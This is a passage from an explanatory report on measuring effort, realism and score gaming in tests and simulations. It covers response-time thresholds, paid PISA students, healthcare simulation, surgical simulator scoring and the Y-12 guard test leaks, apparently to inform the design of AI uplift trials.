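| 2 | 4 | 28 | Solution behavior |
| 3 | 8 | 63 | Solution behavior |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | Solution behavior |
| 5 | 6 | 35 | Solution behavior |
| 6 | 10 | 7 | Rapid guess |
| 7 | 5 | 22 | Solution behavior |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | Rapid guess |
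| 9 | 8 | 2 | Rapid guess |
| 10 | 5 | 19 | Solution behavior |

Seven of the ten responses count as solution behavior, so her response-time effort is 0.7. If the researchers had used a five-second threshold for every question, question 6 would also have counted and her score would have been 0.8. Question 4 could be misclassified under either rule, since six seconds is enough to glance at a question, decide it is too hard and guess.

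### Where to set the threshold

The simplest method is to use the same time threshold for every question. The quantum computing researchers compared several methods and chose five seconds. But a fixed threshold can miss guesses on long questions and wrongly flag people who answer short ones quickly.

Another method is to look for a dip in the distribution of response times. If some people guess and others try to answer, the times may form two peaks, and the threshold is set at the dip between them. *Question Type, Cognitive Load, and CEFR Alignment* (2026) used this method on data from a language-learning app whose leaderboard and timer may have encouraged guessing. The dip was at 1.04 seconds, and the researchers removed 5,662 faster responses to multiple-choice questions. But there may be no visible dip when the two groups' response times overlap.

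A mixture model can sometimes find the two groups anyway. It fits two overlapping bell curves to the logarithms of the times and puts the threshold at the low point between the peaks of the combined distribution. The cumulative proportion method instead assumes that rapid guesses are right only as often as chance, and finds the time after which the running share of correct answers leaves that level. But rapid guesses are not always random. In earlier research on four-choice questions that Holopainen and colleagues describe, rapid guessers favored the second option. They were right 33% of the time when that option was correct and 14% of the time when the last option was.

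Holopainen and colleagues tested these methods on simulated responses, for which they knew which ones were guesses:

| Method | Found a usable threshold when there was guessing | Found one when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Dip in the recorded times | 35.8% | 0% |
| Mixture model | 98.2% | Under 0.1% |
| Cumulative proportion | 75% | 13.6% |

The mixture model did best overall, but it had an advantage because the researchers had generated the response times from the same kind of curves that it assumes. In one set of simulations, 10% of responses were guesses by people who seemed to glance at the question first. The model misclassified 6.7% of all responses, and nearly all of these errors were missed guesses, so it missed about two-thirds of the guesses. Even the best possible threshold would have missed more than half of them.

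Results from real people are similar. In *Gauging Misclassification in Rapid Guessing Identification in a Fast-Paced Vocabulary Test*, Holopainen and colleagues separately measured how fast each person could make a simple choice, and treated vocabulary answers faster than that as guesses. By this standard, nine threshold methods misclassified 8.0% to 16.4% of responses, and they missed guesses more often than they labeled real answers as guesses. The speed check could detect only the most thoughtless guesses, so the methods probably missed others too.

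Later in 2026, the same researchers proposed a method that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification*, choose the threshold that reveals the most about people's answers:

information = uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty that remains once we know whether it was fast or slow

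Suppose 100 of 1,000 people guess within five seconds and 25% of them are right, while 60% of the others are right. A threshold at five seconds gives 0.033 bits of information about whether an answer is right. If a threshold at 20 seconds put another 200 people who were really working into the fast group, it would give only 0.008 bits, so the method would choose five seconds. The method can also use the option each person picked, so it works for opinion surveys, which have no correct answers. But the threshold it chooses may separate other groups, such as quick, weak pupils from slow, strong ones.

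The researchers applied the new method to 98 mathematics questions from PISA 2022, with data from 10,256 Finnish students, and concluded that it was a viable alternative to the older methods. But PISA doesn't record who was guessing, so its data cannot show which method is most accurate.

### Surprise payments in the United States and Shanghai

Response times can show that someone did not try, but not how well she would have done if she had. In *Measuring Success in Education*, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017) tested this by paying some students for correct answers. Tenth-grade students in the United States and Shanghai had 25 minutes to answer 25 mathematics questions from past PISA tests. Just before the test, the researchers handed each student in the paid group an envelope with $25, or a similar amount in Chinese currency, and said they would take back $1 for each wrong or unanswered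 question. The students had not known about the money beforehand, so it could not have affected how much they studied.

The money raised American students' scores by about 1.4 to 1.6 questions, or 0.20 to 0.23 standard deviations. Most of the gain came in the second half of the test, where many unpaid students had stopped answering. Payment raised the share of questions attempted there by about ten percentage points. The share of attempted questions that students got right also rose, by about four percentage points in each half of the test, so they were not simply guessing more.

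The money made no significant difference in Shanghai. The 2017 paper covers 280 students there, and the study's registry entry (Gneezy, 2018) gives a final total of 656, compared with 447 in the United States. Gneezy and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that Shanghai students were already trying hard. Another possible explanation is that they had less room to improve, since unpaid students averaged 20.5 out of 25 in Shanghai and 10.2 in the United States. The researchers doubt this explanation because the largest gain in the first Shanghai sample was at the highest-performing school.

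Gneezy and colleagues estimated that the same extra effort on the real PISA would raise the American mathematics score by 22 to 24 points, enough to move the country from 36th to 19th in the 2012 rankings. That change in rank assumes that students in other countries would not also do better if paid. The American sample came from only two schools, one a private boarding school. In the published version, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019) are more cautious than in the draft, writing only that the results "raise the possibility" that rankings partly reflect motivation.

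Real PISA data fit the idea that American students lose interest. In 2009, they were about six percentage points less likely to answer a question correctly if it came at the end of the test rather than the beginning. Different students saw questions in different orders, so harder questions at the end cannot explain the drop. Tiredness could explain it, although the effect of payment suggests that many students could have kept going.

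Payment led American students of all abilities to attempt more questions, but it raised scores mainly among those who already knew enough to answer them, and the weakest students gained little. Effort could also have unequal effects in an uplift trial. If an AI system gives novices enough knowledge to benefit from trying harder, extra effort would help the assisted group more than the unassisted one. A trial in which neither group tried hard would then underestimate the uplift ratio.

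### Incentives and intelligence scores

Research on intelligence tests once seemed to show a much larger effect. In 2011, Angela Duckworth and colleagues combined earlier experiments and found that incentives raised scores by 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly ten IQ points. Penn Today's *What role does motivation play in IQ testing?* (2011) reported a gain of about four points for people with above-average scores and almost 15 for people with below-average scores. In a second study, the researchers rated adolescent boys' motivation from videos of them taking an IQ test. The ratings were related to both the boys' scores and their later success.

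Duckworth and colleagues retracted the paper in May 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025), their analysis had included a 1978 experiment by Stephen Breuning, whom a government investigation later found to have fabricated results in other research. The journal that published the experiment had since retracted it over concerns about its data. Without it, the combined effect was smaller but still statistically significant. However, all four of the researchers' tests now gave strong evidence of publication bias, the tendency for studies with striking results to be published more often. After they corrected for this bias, the effect fell to 0.16 standard deviations and was no longer significant. The video study did not depend on the 1978 data, but it can't show that motivation caused the higher scores, since boys who found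 the test easy may have looked more motivated.

Bates (2025) argues in *Is Trying Harder Enough?* that trying harder does not raise intelligence scores. In two experiments with 500 and 1,237 paid online volunteers, he gave everyone a three-minute reasoning test, then offered £2 each to a randomly chosen half if they improved on a second test. Before the second test, he asked people how hard they planned to try. The offer raised planned effort in both experiments, but Bates found no significant effect of effort on scores.

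These results do not rule out a modest effect. In the larger experiment, the offer raised planned effort by about a third of a standard deviation. One standard deviation more effort raised scores by an estimated 0.27 standard deviations, with a plausible range of −0.07 to 0.62. At the top of that range, the offer would have raised scores by about 0.2 standard deviations, similar to the effect of paying American students. In the smaller experiment, volunteers had rated their effort on the first test at about 21 out of 25, so they may have had little room to try harder.

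Test length may explain some of the difference between Bates's results and those of Gneezy and colleagues. Few people give up during a three-minute test, but many of the American students did during a 25-minute one. Bates says that effort matters for goals that require persistence over time. If so, low effort should be a bigger problem in a laboratory trial that lasts weeks than in an intelligence test.

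### Removing people who did not try

Removing disengaged people from the data can make the results less accurate, because people who do not try may also differ in ability. Suppose 80 of 100 students try and average 60%. The other 20 guess and average 25%, but would have averaged 40% if they had tried. If everyone had tried, the class would have averaged 56%. The recorded average is 53%, which is three points too low, and removing the 20 guessers raises it to 60%, which is four points too high.

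Researchers can instead remove only the rapid guesses and keep the person's other answers. But people sometimes guess because they can see that a question is too hard for them, and dropping those answers means judging them only on easier questions. The model in *An Application of Item Response Time* (Wise and DeMars, 2006) treats a slow answer as evidence of ability but assumes that a rapid guess is right only by chance. Other models avoid a strict time threshold by estimating the probability that each answer was a serious attempt. Both kinds of model depend on assumptions about how disengaged people would have performed if they had tried.

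In a randomized trial, removing people can create a difference between groups that were equal at the start. Suppose an AI system has no effect on ability. Each group has 50 strong volunteers, 40% of whom succeed if they keep trying, and 50 weak ones, 10% of whom do. If everyone keeps trying, 25 people succeed in each group and the uplift ratio is 1. Now suppose 40 of the weak volunteers without AI lose heart and give up, while everyone with AI continues:

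| Analysis | With AI | Without AI | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps trying | 25 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Some give up, everyone counted | 25 of 100 | 21 of 100 | 1.19 |
| Some give up and are removed | 25 of 100 | 21 of 60 | 0.71 |

Removing the people who gave up makes the AI system appear to lower performance, because mostly strong volunteers remain in the group without it. Counting everyone gives a ratio above 1, which may still be informative, since a system that keeps people from giving up could also help a real misuser. Researchers should therefore base the main result on everyone they assigned, and separately report the result without those who gave up. They could also measure effort on a practice task before assigning people to groups, and exclude those who do not try. This keeps the groups comparable, though the results would then apply only to people who try.

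### Effort over hours or weeks

Response-time effort does not work for long tasks. Wise and Gao note in *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests* (2017) that the measure is intended for multiple-choice questions that people must answer before moving on. A volunteer in a laboratory can work on several things at once, return to an earlier step or wait overnight for cells to grow. Laboratory work has no minimum reading time that separates real work from guessing, and a person can spend a whole afternoon at the bench without trying hard.

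The Cambridge trial, with 153 volunteers and five tasks, also produced too little data. Holopainen and colleagues found thresholds harder to set with 500 responses to a question than with 2,500. Even with a good threshold for each task, a volunteer's response-time effort could take only six values.

Idle time is the nearest substitute, but a pause may mean that someone is thinking. *Understanding Student Effort Using Response-Time Propensities During Problem Solving* (2026) warns that slow work by more proficient students may be careful rather than lazy. Among less proficient students, long delays were less likely to lead to learning, especially early in practice, and could be a sign of trouble getting started. Timing was most informative near the beginning of a session, so in an uplift trial, a long delay before a novice begins may be a better indicator of effort than a pause halfway through.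 Researchers would also have to subtract any waiting the procedure requires. They should not automatically discard the longest times, as the language-app researchers did with the slowest 5% of attempts, because in a trial those may come from people who are losing interest.

Abandoned attempts are closer to the unanswered questions in the American schools. Researchers can record whether a volunteer tries again after a failure, how long she waits, and whether she changes her method. But an unfinished attempt is not always a sign of low effort. It is sensible to drop a hopeless approach for a better one, and a volunteer who keeps repeating the same failed step every day may have stopped thinking. The American students were not penalized for wrong answers, so they had no good reason to leave questions blank, but a volunteer with limited time may have good reason to give up on one task and move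 to another.

Attendance is the easiest indicator to record, but it shows only that someone came. The Cambridge volunteers attended nearly every session, and they were paid by the hour to do so. Attendance is most useful when it falls, particularly if it falls in only one group.

Volunteers can also rate their own effort, but their ratings may depend on how well they think they did. In another study, Bates asked 393 people about their effort before and after a short test. Ratings given before the test had almost no correlation with scores (0.03), but those given afterward had a correlation of 0.24. Some people may have concluded that they had tried hard because the test had gone well. In an uplift trial, volunteers whose chatbot gave them confident answers might likewise think they did well and overrate their effort. Asking volunteers at the start of each session how hard they plan to try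 would partly avoid this, although by the second week their plans will reflect how the first week went. Volunteers may also not try as hard as they planned, so researchers would need to compare these ratings with what volunteers went on to do.

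## Agreeing to treat a healthcare simulation as real

Before a healthcare simulation, instructors ask trainees to treat a mannequin or an actor as a patient and to behave as they would at work. If trainees could do this fully, knowing that the patient isn't real would matter much less. Their own accounts suggest that they only partly manage it.

### What the fiction contract covers

The fiction contract is the agreement between trainees and instructors to treat a simulation as real within stated limits. In the lecture slides *Simulation*, Dieckmann takes the idea from the writer Umberto Eco and lists ambiguous information, people's roles and competencies, and the borders of the scenario as matters for the contract to address.

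Instructors usually set these limits in a briefing. In the exercise described in *Infant Trauma Management in the Emergency Department*, the instructors explained what each member of staff would do, what the mannequin could not do and which resources were available. They settled contentious points in advance and told trainees that the results would be used only for their own learning. In *From Realism to Learner Engagement*, Pico, Evain and colleagues (2026) also want instructors to explain that a simulation's realism depends partly on how authentically the trainees respond.

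In return, trainees agree to take part properly, respect each other and keep what happens confidential. Instructors may need to explain that the contract covers how trainees speak to the patient, relatives and colleagues, as well as hands-on procedures. Alinier and Oriot (2022), in *Simulation-based education*, warn that most trainees will otherwise think it covers only the procedures.

Instructors may withhold some information from trainees. For example, they may hide a fault in the equipment, speed up the effect of a drug, or have an actor playing a colleague prepare the wrong medicine. Alinier and Oriot defend this "benevolent deception", arguing that trainees have agreed to a realistic situation, which can include surprises, and that instructors can explain the trick afterward. They also recommend warning trainees that the patient may die whatever they do. These terms are reasonable for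 teaching, but trainees who know that tricks are allowed have a reason to look for them.

### Three modes of reality in one scenario

In 2007, Dieckmann, Gaba and Rall described simulation as a social practice. Dieckmann (2020), in *The unexpected and the non-fitting*, explains that people in a social practice interact with each other and their surroundings according to official and unofficial rules. In a simulation, an official rule might be to speak to the mannequin as if it were a patient, and an unofficial one might be that something always goes wrong. On this view, a simulation's realism depends on both the equipment and what people do with it.

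Dieckmann, Gaba and Rall distinguished three modes of thinking about reality: physical, semantical and phenomenal. Suppose a trainee is treating a mannequin that represents a man with pneumonia. The man's oxygen level is falling, which might turn a real patient's lips blue. The mannequin's skin cannot change color, so a blue light comes on beneath the skin.

| Mode | What it concerns | In this scenario |
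|---|---|---|
| Physical | Things people can measure, such as size, weight and time | Plastic skin with a blue light under it |
| Semantical | Information and how facts relate to each other | Blue means too little oxygen, so giving oxygen should help |
| Phenomenal | What the person directly experiences, including emotions and beliefs | The trainee feels alarmed, or finds the light funny |

The light is a poor physical copy of blue lips. Alinier and Oriot point out that real blueness can vary in intensity and can also affect the fingers and toes. But the scenario can still make sense semantically, even if the instructor turns off the light and just says, "His lips are blue." It stops making sense if the trainee gives oxygen correctly and the patient gets worse for no medical reason. The phenomenal mode can fail even when the other two work, because a trainee can understand what the light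 means and give the right treatment without feeling any urgency.

Participants in the interview study *From fairies to SimMan* (2016) tolerated physical flaws much better than semantic ones. Kauppi, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring realism in high-fidelity ambulance simulation*, found something similar among 16 Swedish ambulance clinicians, who worked in pairs to treat an actor pretending to be short of breath. The clinicians accepted fake medicine vials and an unfamiliar equipment bag. They were more bothered by missing the drive to the scene, when they would normally prepare, and by a patient who did not seem ill enough. These are opinions about what felt disruptive, but an unnoticed flaw could still change how someone works.

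Dieckmann's slides also offer a simple formula:

simulation = (reality − *X*) + *Y*

The simulated pneumonia case leaves out some things, such as skin that turns blue, and adds others, such as the blue light and an instructor who is watching. A more realistic mannequin would leave out less, but the instructor would still be there.

### Fidelity and functional task alignment

Fidelity is hard to measure consistently. In *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training*, Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues (2014) describe trying to rate the fidelity of the simulators in each study during a review of medical simulation research. They could not agree with each other, and individual raters were inconsistent in their own ratings. One reviewer noted that the same mannequin head could have low fidelity for inserting a breathing tube but high fidelity for passing a tube through the nose into the stomach.

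Hamstra and colleagues therefore proposed replacing the term with "physical resemblance", for how a simulator looks, sounds and feels, and "functional task alignment", for how well its demands match those of the clinical task. Their example is an earlier study that used a coffee cup and drinking straws to teach people to guide an instrument through the urinary tract. Experts had first worked out which features of the real task mattered. A black dot represented one anatomical landmark. It looked nothing like the landmark, but learners needed to know only the location.

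The evidence behind this proposal is about teaching. Hamstra and colleagues argue that people can learn as much, or nearly as much, from a simulator that looks less like a patient, provided that its functions match the task. This does not show that people behave in the simulator as they would at work. A surgeon may learn to steer an instrument by practicing with the cup and straws, but her practice cannot show when she would abandon a real operation because the patient was bleeding.

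Researchers who want to predict behavior therefore have to reproduce the decisions they care about as well as the manual skills. The Cambridge trial, for example, reproduced much of the manual work but not the decisions about whether to risk getting caught.

### Whether to ask trainees to suspend disbelief

Many instructors ask trainees to suspend disbelief. For Hamstra and colleagues, this means being willing to ignore features irrelevant to the task, such as the appearance of the black dot. Pico and colleagues add that trainees have to imagine what a simulation lacks, which can take attention away from the patient. If the instructor acknowledges the flaws at the start, trainees can stop worrying about them.

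Dieckmann's slides distinguish the fiction contract from the willing suspension of disbelief. One way to understand the difference is that the contract concerns what trainees do, which an instructor can see, while suspending disbelief concerns their state of mind, which an instructor can't see. A trainee can keep to the contract by giving oxygen promptly while fully aware that she is looking at a light.

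Asking trainees to overlook oddities can also teach them bad habits. Alinier and Oriot discuss simulators for machines that add oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. Instructors often alter the tubing to make the simulation work, and trainees who learn to ignore visible alterations might ignore a fault in a real machine. Beginners are especially at risk because they do not yet know which oddities exist only in the simulation.

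Telling participants to act as if a patient were real also creates a problem when the purpose is to measure behavior, because they have to predict what they would do with a real patient and then do it. People can be bad at such predictions, as FeldmanHall's experiment with money and shocks suggested.

### Expecting a crisis

Some of the ambulance clinicians in Kauppi's study expected a "twist" because the scenarios they had taken part in as students became steadily harder. They stayed ready for something unexpected even though the researchers had told them to follow their usual routines. One clinician seemed to consider it a flaw that the simulation did not get harder.

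Medical students in Australia had similar expectations. In *How does moulage contribute to medical students' perceived engagement in simulation?* (Stokes-Parish, Duvivier and Jolly, 2020), 33 students treated a mannequin representing an injured mountain biker, then watched a video of themselves and explained what they had been thinking. Some had expected the patient to collapse. One said, "I thought you're going to make him crash on me." They expected this mostly because earlier simulations had ended in resuscitation.

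A trainee who expects the patient to collapse may respond faster than she would on an ordinary shift, much as airline pilots cope better with emergencies they have rehearsed. She may also neglect a minor problem because she assumes it will lead to a bigger one. Neither study measured how often people expected a crisis or how that expectation affected the treatment they gave.

The students also looked for hidden meaning in what the nurse said. The researchers had told the actor playing the nurse not to prompt them, but one student assumed that anything she mentioned "must be the main important thing". This makes it harder to interpret tests in which an actor deliberately gives bad advice. Alinier and Oriot, for example, suggest having a senior nurse insist on the wrong procedure to see whether trainees challenge her. A trainee who obeys may be too deferential at work, or may assume that the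 nurse is there to help trainees through the scenario.

### Skipping steps and asking for information

Some steps are impossible or unsafe in a simulation. The clinicians in Kauppi's study could not insert a needle into the actor's vein or give real drugs, and their oxygen tank was empty. One said this made it harder to become immersed. Skipping the needle also made part of the job easier, since finding a vein takes time and can fail. This omission may make treatment look quicker and more reliable than it is.

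Simulations also add steps to routine checks. An experienced clinician told Kauppi and colleagues that he normally holds a patient's wrist and listens to their breathing while they talk, without mentioning it. In the simulation, clinicians had to say aloud what they were checking so that someone could supply the result. A nurse quoted in *An Exploration of Nurses' Experience Following a Face-to-Face or Web-Based Intervention* had to ask an actor whether they were sweating or clammy, which made it "obviously not real".

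Someone has to provide such information. *Method matters*, a video study of 31 scenarios from three simulation centers, identified four methods instructors used to do so and found that the choice of method affected how the scenarios played out.

Trainees may describe an action or ask for its result, even when they could perform it, because earlier simulations taught them to. One of the Australian students was used to exams in which she said everything out loud, a habit she called "so bad clinically". Another asked for the patient's heart rate, as in earlier simulations, instead of feeling for a pulse.

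### More careful than at work, or less

Some ambulance clinicians thought they had talked more and worked more slowly than they would with a real patient. But the clinician Kauppi and colleagues quote on this point said people check things off faster in a simulation. Both could be true, since a clinician may explain more to an imagined audience but spend less time on each check. Some also felt watched by the cameras and adjusted where they stood. The interviews lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, and each clinician spoke in front of the colleague they had just worked with, which may have made them less willing to admit carelessness.

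Simulations can also make people less careful. In *Stress responses and experiences of surgical trainees in simulation-based training*, a trainee said of a simple practice box, "I feel like there's nothing you can do wrong here." That freedom is useful for practicing stitches, but it could hide how cautiously the trainee would operate on a person.

### An experiment with painted wounds

Stokes-Parish and colleagues also tested whether greater realism changed what the students did. They randomly assigned students to a mannequin with no visible wounds, crude wounds or realistic ones. When there were no visible wounds, the nurse described the injuries instead. The researchers had usable data on 32 students:

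| | No visible wounds | Crude wounds | Realistic wounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wore gloves | 1 of 9 | 2 of 13 | 5 of 10 |
| Cleaned their hands at the start | 3 of 9 | 6 of 13 | 6 of 10 |
| Felt the abdomen for injuries | 8 of 9 | 13 of 13 | 6 of 10 |
| Average immersion score | 33.4 | 43.2 | 37.4 |

A clean mannequin does not pose the danger that gloves protect against. Students who saw realistic blood wore gloves more often, and some said the blood had reminded them to, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even if the other two groups are combined, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

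Significantly fewer students felt the abdomen when the wounds were realistic, so realism did not improve every action. Stokes-Parish and colleagues suggest that students in the other groups concentrated on the abdomen because they had fewer convincing injuries to look at elsewhere. Realistic wounds may therefore have changed what students paid attention to, rather than making them more thorough. This result could also be due to chance, because the researchers compared many actions.

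In the Australian study, realistic wounds did not significantly change how quickly students acted, but the groups were too small to support firm conclusions. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 18 students in each group to detect a large effect reliably. They contrast their results with a 2018 experiment by Mills and others, in which paramedicine students began treatment sooner when the wounds were visible.

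### Engagement and valid scores

Instructors often assume that the more engaged trainees are, the more their performance reveals about how they would treat real patients. This assumption is difficult to test because researchers have a limited understanding of what engagement is and how to measure it (Padgett, Cristancho and colleagues, 2018, *Engagement*).

The immersion scores in the Australian experiment came from a tool that Engström, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues (2016) used in *The impact of contextualization on immersion in healthcare simulation*. Observers look for ten kinds of events, such as natural interaction with the mannequin, which indicates more immersion, or a jump in time, which indicates less. Because the tool counts natural behavior as a sign of immersion, its scores cannot independently show that immersion makes behavior more realistic.

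The experiment gives the claim little support. Immersion scores did not differ significantly between the groups, and students in all three said they felt engaged, including those who rarely wore gloves. A student can also be absorbed in the wrong thing, such as working out what the instructor has planned. And someone who seems disengaged may be afraid. Participants interviewed for *What can simulation educators learn from the reluctant participant?* described intense anxiety about looking bad in front of colleagues, which made it harder to take part.

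Even real engagement could make a score less accurate, depending on what the score is for. Suppose a nurse normally carries out six of ten recommended checks. In a simulation, she might do four if she is bored and nine if she is absorbed and eager to do well. The score of nine is a better guide to what she can do, but it is further than the four from her usual six.

A better test would randomly assign trainees to different briefings and later compare their simulated performance with how they treat unannounced standardized patients. One briefing could say that some scenarios contain no crisis, while another says nothing about it. The wording could matter a great deal, since a warning about possible deception led some of the security testers to look for decoys. If the first briefing brought trainees' simulated behavior closer to their ordinary practice, its scores would be more valid predictors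 of that practice, whether or not the trainees felt more engaged.

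## Exploiting scoring rules and learning simulator-specific habits

A trainee can be fully engaged in a simulation and still earn points for the wrong things. Suppose a surgical trainee's score on a simulator rises from 60 to 85 in a week, but she would operate on a patient no better than before. She may have deliberately gamed the score by using a risky shortcut that the simulator does not penalize, or she may just have got used to the controls, as anyone would. Either way, she may also have learned a habit that harms her real work, such as pulling too hard because the simulated tissue never tears. An evaluator could not tell from the score alone which of these happened.

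### Checklists in clinical exams

Medical schools often use an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which students move between short stations where they might interview an actor playing a patient. Examiners commonly mark students against a checklist of questions and actions. A student who knows this can earn marks by asking every question that might be on the list, whether or not the answers help her reach a diagnosis.

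Some medical students admit to tailoring their consultations to the mark sheet. For *Fourth-year medical students' experiences of diagnostic consultations*, Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith (2019) filmed 12 students at a UK medical school during 21 practice consultations that closely resembled an OSCE. The students had seven minutes with each actor while a clinician filled in a checklist. Afterward, the students watched the videos and described what they had been thinking. One had asked some questions only because she thought they "would be a mark on the sheet". Another had asked questions so quickly that she did not always process the answers. A third was sure that he could get full marks by memorizing a list for every station that might come up.

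The students also treated the exam as evidence about the patient. One assumed that a heart tracing must show something wrong because the examiners had provided it. Another expected that after a station on heart tracings, the next would be about something else. These clues would be useless in a clinic, where several patients in a row can have the same problem.

Not all of this was deliberate gaming. Some students asked questions without knowing why, and one said teachers had drilled them to ask about smoking. On a checklist, these students earn the same marks as a student who asks with a diagnosis in mind. But interviews with 12 volunteers from one school cannot show how common this is or how much it affects scores.

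Checklist scores do seem to reflect training. Wood and Pugh compared them with examiners' ratings of performance quality for internal medicine residents in their first four years. Only one of 27 stations showed a rise in ratings with training but not in checklist scores, while 13 showed equal rises in both. Wood and Pugh say the common belief that checklists miss growing expertise comes mainly from a study of two psychiatry stations. However, more experienced residents may also have had more exam practice, so some of the rise could reflect better knowledge of what examiners want.

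A different scoring rule can change how students behave. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* found a strong correlation between checklist scores and ratings of broader areas of performance. But it also describes earlier research by McIlroy and others, in which students who expected a checklist did better on the checklist and worse on the ratings than students who expected ratings. Ratings therefore discourage reciting lists, but students still adapt to what they think the examiner wants.

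The best scoring rule depends on which behavior examiners want to encourage. *Competence by Design* reports that practical and oral exams for medical specialists in Canada have moved from checklists to overall ratings, which reward thoughtful answers more than complete ones. *Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals* raises the more serious concern that a candidate can collect many checklist marks, miss something essential and still pass.

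### Speed, damage and X-rays in surgical simulators

Virtual-reality surgical trainers score people automatically, often on how long they take and how far their instrument tips travel. Both measures can reward efficient surgery, but a trainee can also save time by handling tissue roughly, or shorten the path by cutting close to a blood vessel instead of going around it. The systematic review *Towards best practice in developing motor skills* warns that people can do a task "quick and dirty", and recommends measuring errors or excessive force as well as time.

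Kengen, IJgosse and colleagues (2021), in *Speed versus damage*, tested how strongly feedback on either speed or damage affects the other. Eighty-three medical students, nearly all without experience of keyhole surgery, repeated two identical series of simulated tasks over up to four sessions. After each task, the simulator reported only their speed in one series and only the damage they had done in the other. The students knew which series they were in, and half began with each.

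The researchers analyzed three tasks in four sessions, for 12 comparisons. Students were significantly faster with feedback on speed in all 12, and did significantly less damage with feedback on damage in 11. The same students could therefore look fast or careful depending on what the simulator reported. A score that counted only time would have favored their more damaging technique, even though they were not cheating.

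Simulators can also score novices above experts by accident. Jacobsen, Ghidinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of surgical skills on a novel expert-informed immersive virtual reality simulator*, had 12 trainees and 11 experienced surgeons repair a simulated broken wrist with a metal plate and screws. The surgeons did significantly better on nine of 32 measures, but the trainees did better on one, the distance between the screws and the fracture lines. A surgeon would normally feel a screw enter a fracture line, but the simulator could not reproduce that sensation, and a misplaced screw did not loosen the repair. The trainees also tended to put the plate in a position that happened to keep the screws away from the fracture lines.

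Jacobsen and colleagues dropped this measure from the total score. The surgeons then averaged 61.9 points and the trainees −1.6, a gap of about 64 points. Judging by the published averages, keeping the measure would have reduced the gap to about 53 points, which would still have separated the groups clearly. But anyone using this measure alone to choose surgeons would have chosen the wrong people.

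Counting X-rays can mislead in the same way. On the hip-surgery simulator in *Teaching basic trauma*, novices took significantly fewer X-rays than experts and positioned a guide wire less well. Their low count could look efficient, because surgeons try to limit X-rays to reduce radiation. The experts may have been checking their work more carefully. They may also have taken more images than they would in a hospital, since simulated X-rays expose no one to radiation.

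People can adapt to a simulator quickly without trying to exploit it. In *Virtual reality cricothyrotomy*, people practiced cutting an emergency airway in a patient's throat. Over three rounds, their average time fell from 87 to 48 seconds and their score rose from 66 to 89. Experience with video games significantly affected scores, while medical specialty overall did not. In *Simulation of advanced cataract surgery*, novices nearly doubled their scores on one task at the second attempt, and from then on they did not differ significantly from experts. They are unlikely to have gained years of surgical skill in one attempt, so much of the improvement probably came from getting used to the simulator. Researchers who want to measure surgical skill should therefore let people practice with the controls first.

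Simulator scores can still reflect real performance. The eye-surgery simulator in *Clinical Efficacy of Simulated Vitreoretinal Surgery* deducted points for injuries such as damage to the lens or bleeding in the retina. Day-to-day variations in surgeons' scores correlated with how well they performed in the operating room.

### Defenders who had seen the attacks

People can also do well on a test because they have seen its contents beforehand. The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee stores enriched uranium, and its guards practice against mock attackers. On June 26, 2003, they defended the site in four scenarios. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four, which made the site manager suspicious. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two of the defenders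 had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before.

The order of the attacks was secret, but the simulations helped reveal it. Richardson (2004) told Congress in *Statement of Herbert Richardson* that certain events identified each scenario, so the defenders could tell at the start which target was under attack. The two guards denied that what they had seen affected their actions or the directions they gave others. The inspectors judged the results tainted and unreliable.

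The guards may have won because of what they had seen, or the computer's predictions may have been too pessimistic. The exercise could no longer settle the question, even though a live test at Y-12 cost between $50,000 and $85,000.

The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors at Y-12 and nearby sites. Several said managers had been leaking details of mock attacks since the mid-1980s, including which building the attackers would target and whether they would use a diversion. Some said guards had disabled the equipment that registers simulated gunshot wounds, by removing its batteries or covering its sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline. The inspectors found this testimony compelling but had no documents to support or refute it.

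Two employees accused of involvement denied leaking anything. They said that training focused on the site's most vulnerable areas, which the tests also targeted, so a colleague might mistake ordinary preparation for a leak. But one acknowledged that guards had tampered with the equipment years earlier. The security contractor helped plan the tests that its own guards took. The inspectors recommended stronger "firewalls" to prevent the defenders from getting advance information.

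Intent was just as hard to establish nine years later. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) describes how many of Y-12's guards received a written test and its answers in advance. An inspector found a copy in a patrol vehicle the night before the test. Supervisors said they had mistaken it for training material, although its heading identified it as a test. The investigators doubted this explanation but had no direct evidence of intent to cheat. Officials rewrote the test, which was the right response in either case, because seeing the answers in advance would have spoiled the scores whether the cause was carelessness or cheating.

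### Simulator habits outside the simulator

Negative transfer occurs when practicing one task makes people worse at another than they would have been without practice. The clearest way to measure it is to compare people who practiced the first task with an untrained group on the second task.

In *Lack of transfer of skills after virtual reality simulator training*, Våpenstad, Hofstad and colleagues randomly assigned 30 medical students and recent graduates who were new to keyhole surgery to practice on a simulator or to have no practical training. The 16 people in the simulator group repeated five basic tasks until they met strict standards for measures such as time, instrument movement and damage, which took a median of 79 attempts over about three hours. Both groups then removed a gallbladder from a pig's liver inside a training box. Two surgeons rated videos of the operations without knowing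 who had trained.

The untrained group got significantly better ratings overall, and on three of the four skills rated. Våpenstad and colleagues think the simulator's handles caused this, because they reproduced the resistance of tissue unrealistically. The trained students may have learned to respond to forces that a real operation does not produce. They may also have been overconfident, or nervous because they thought the researchers expected them to do better.

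The result is weak evidence of lasting harm. The overall difference had a p-value of 0.047, and with groups this small, the untrained students could have been more able by chance. Within the simulator group, people who needed fewer attempts to pass tended to operate better. They may have been more skilled to begin with, or had less time to learn bad habits from the handles.

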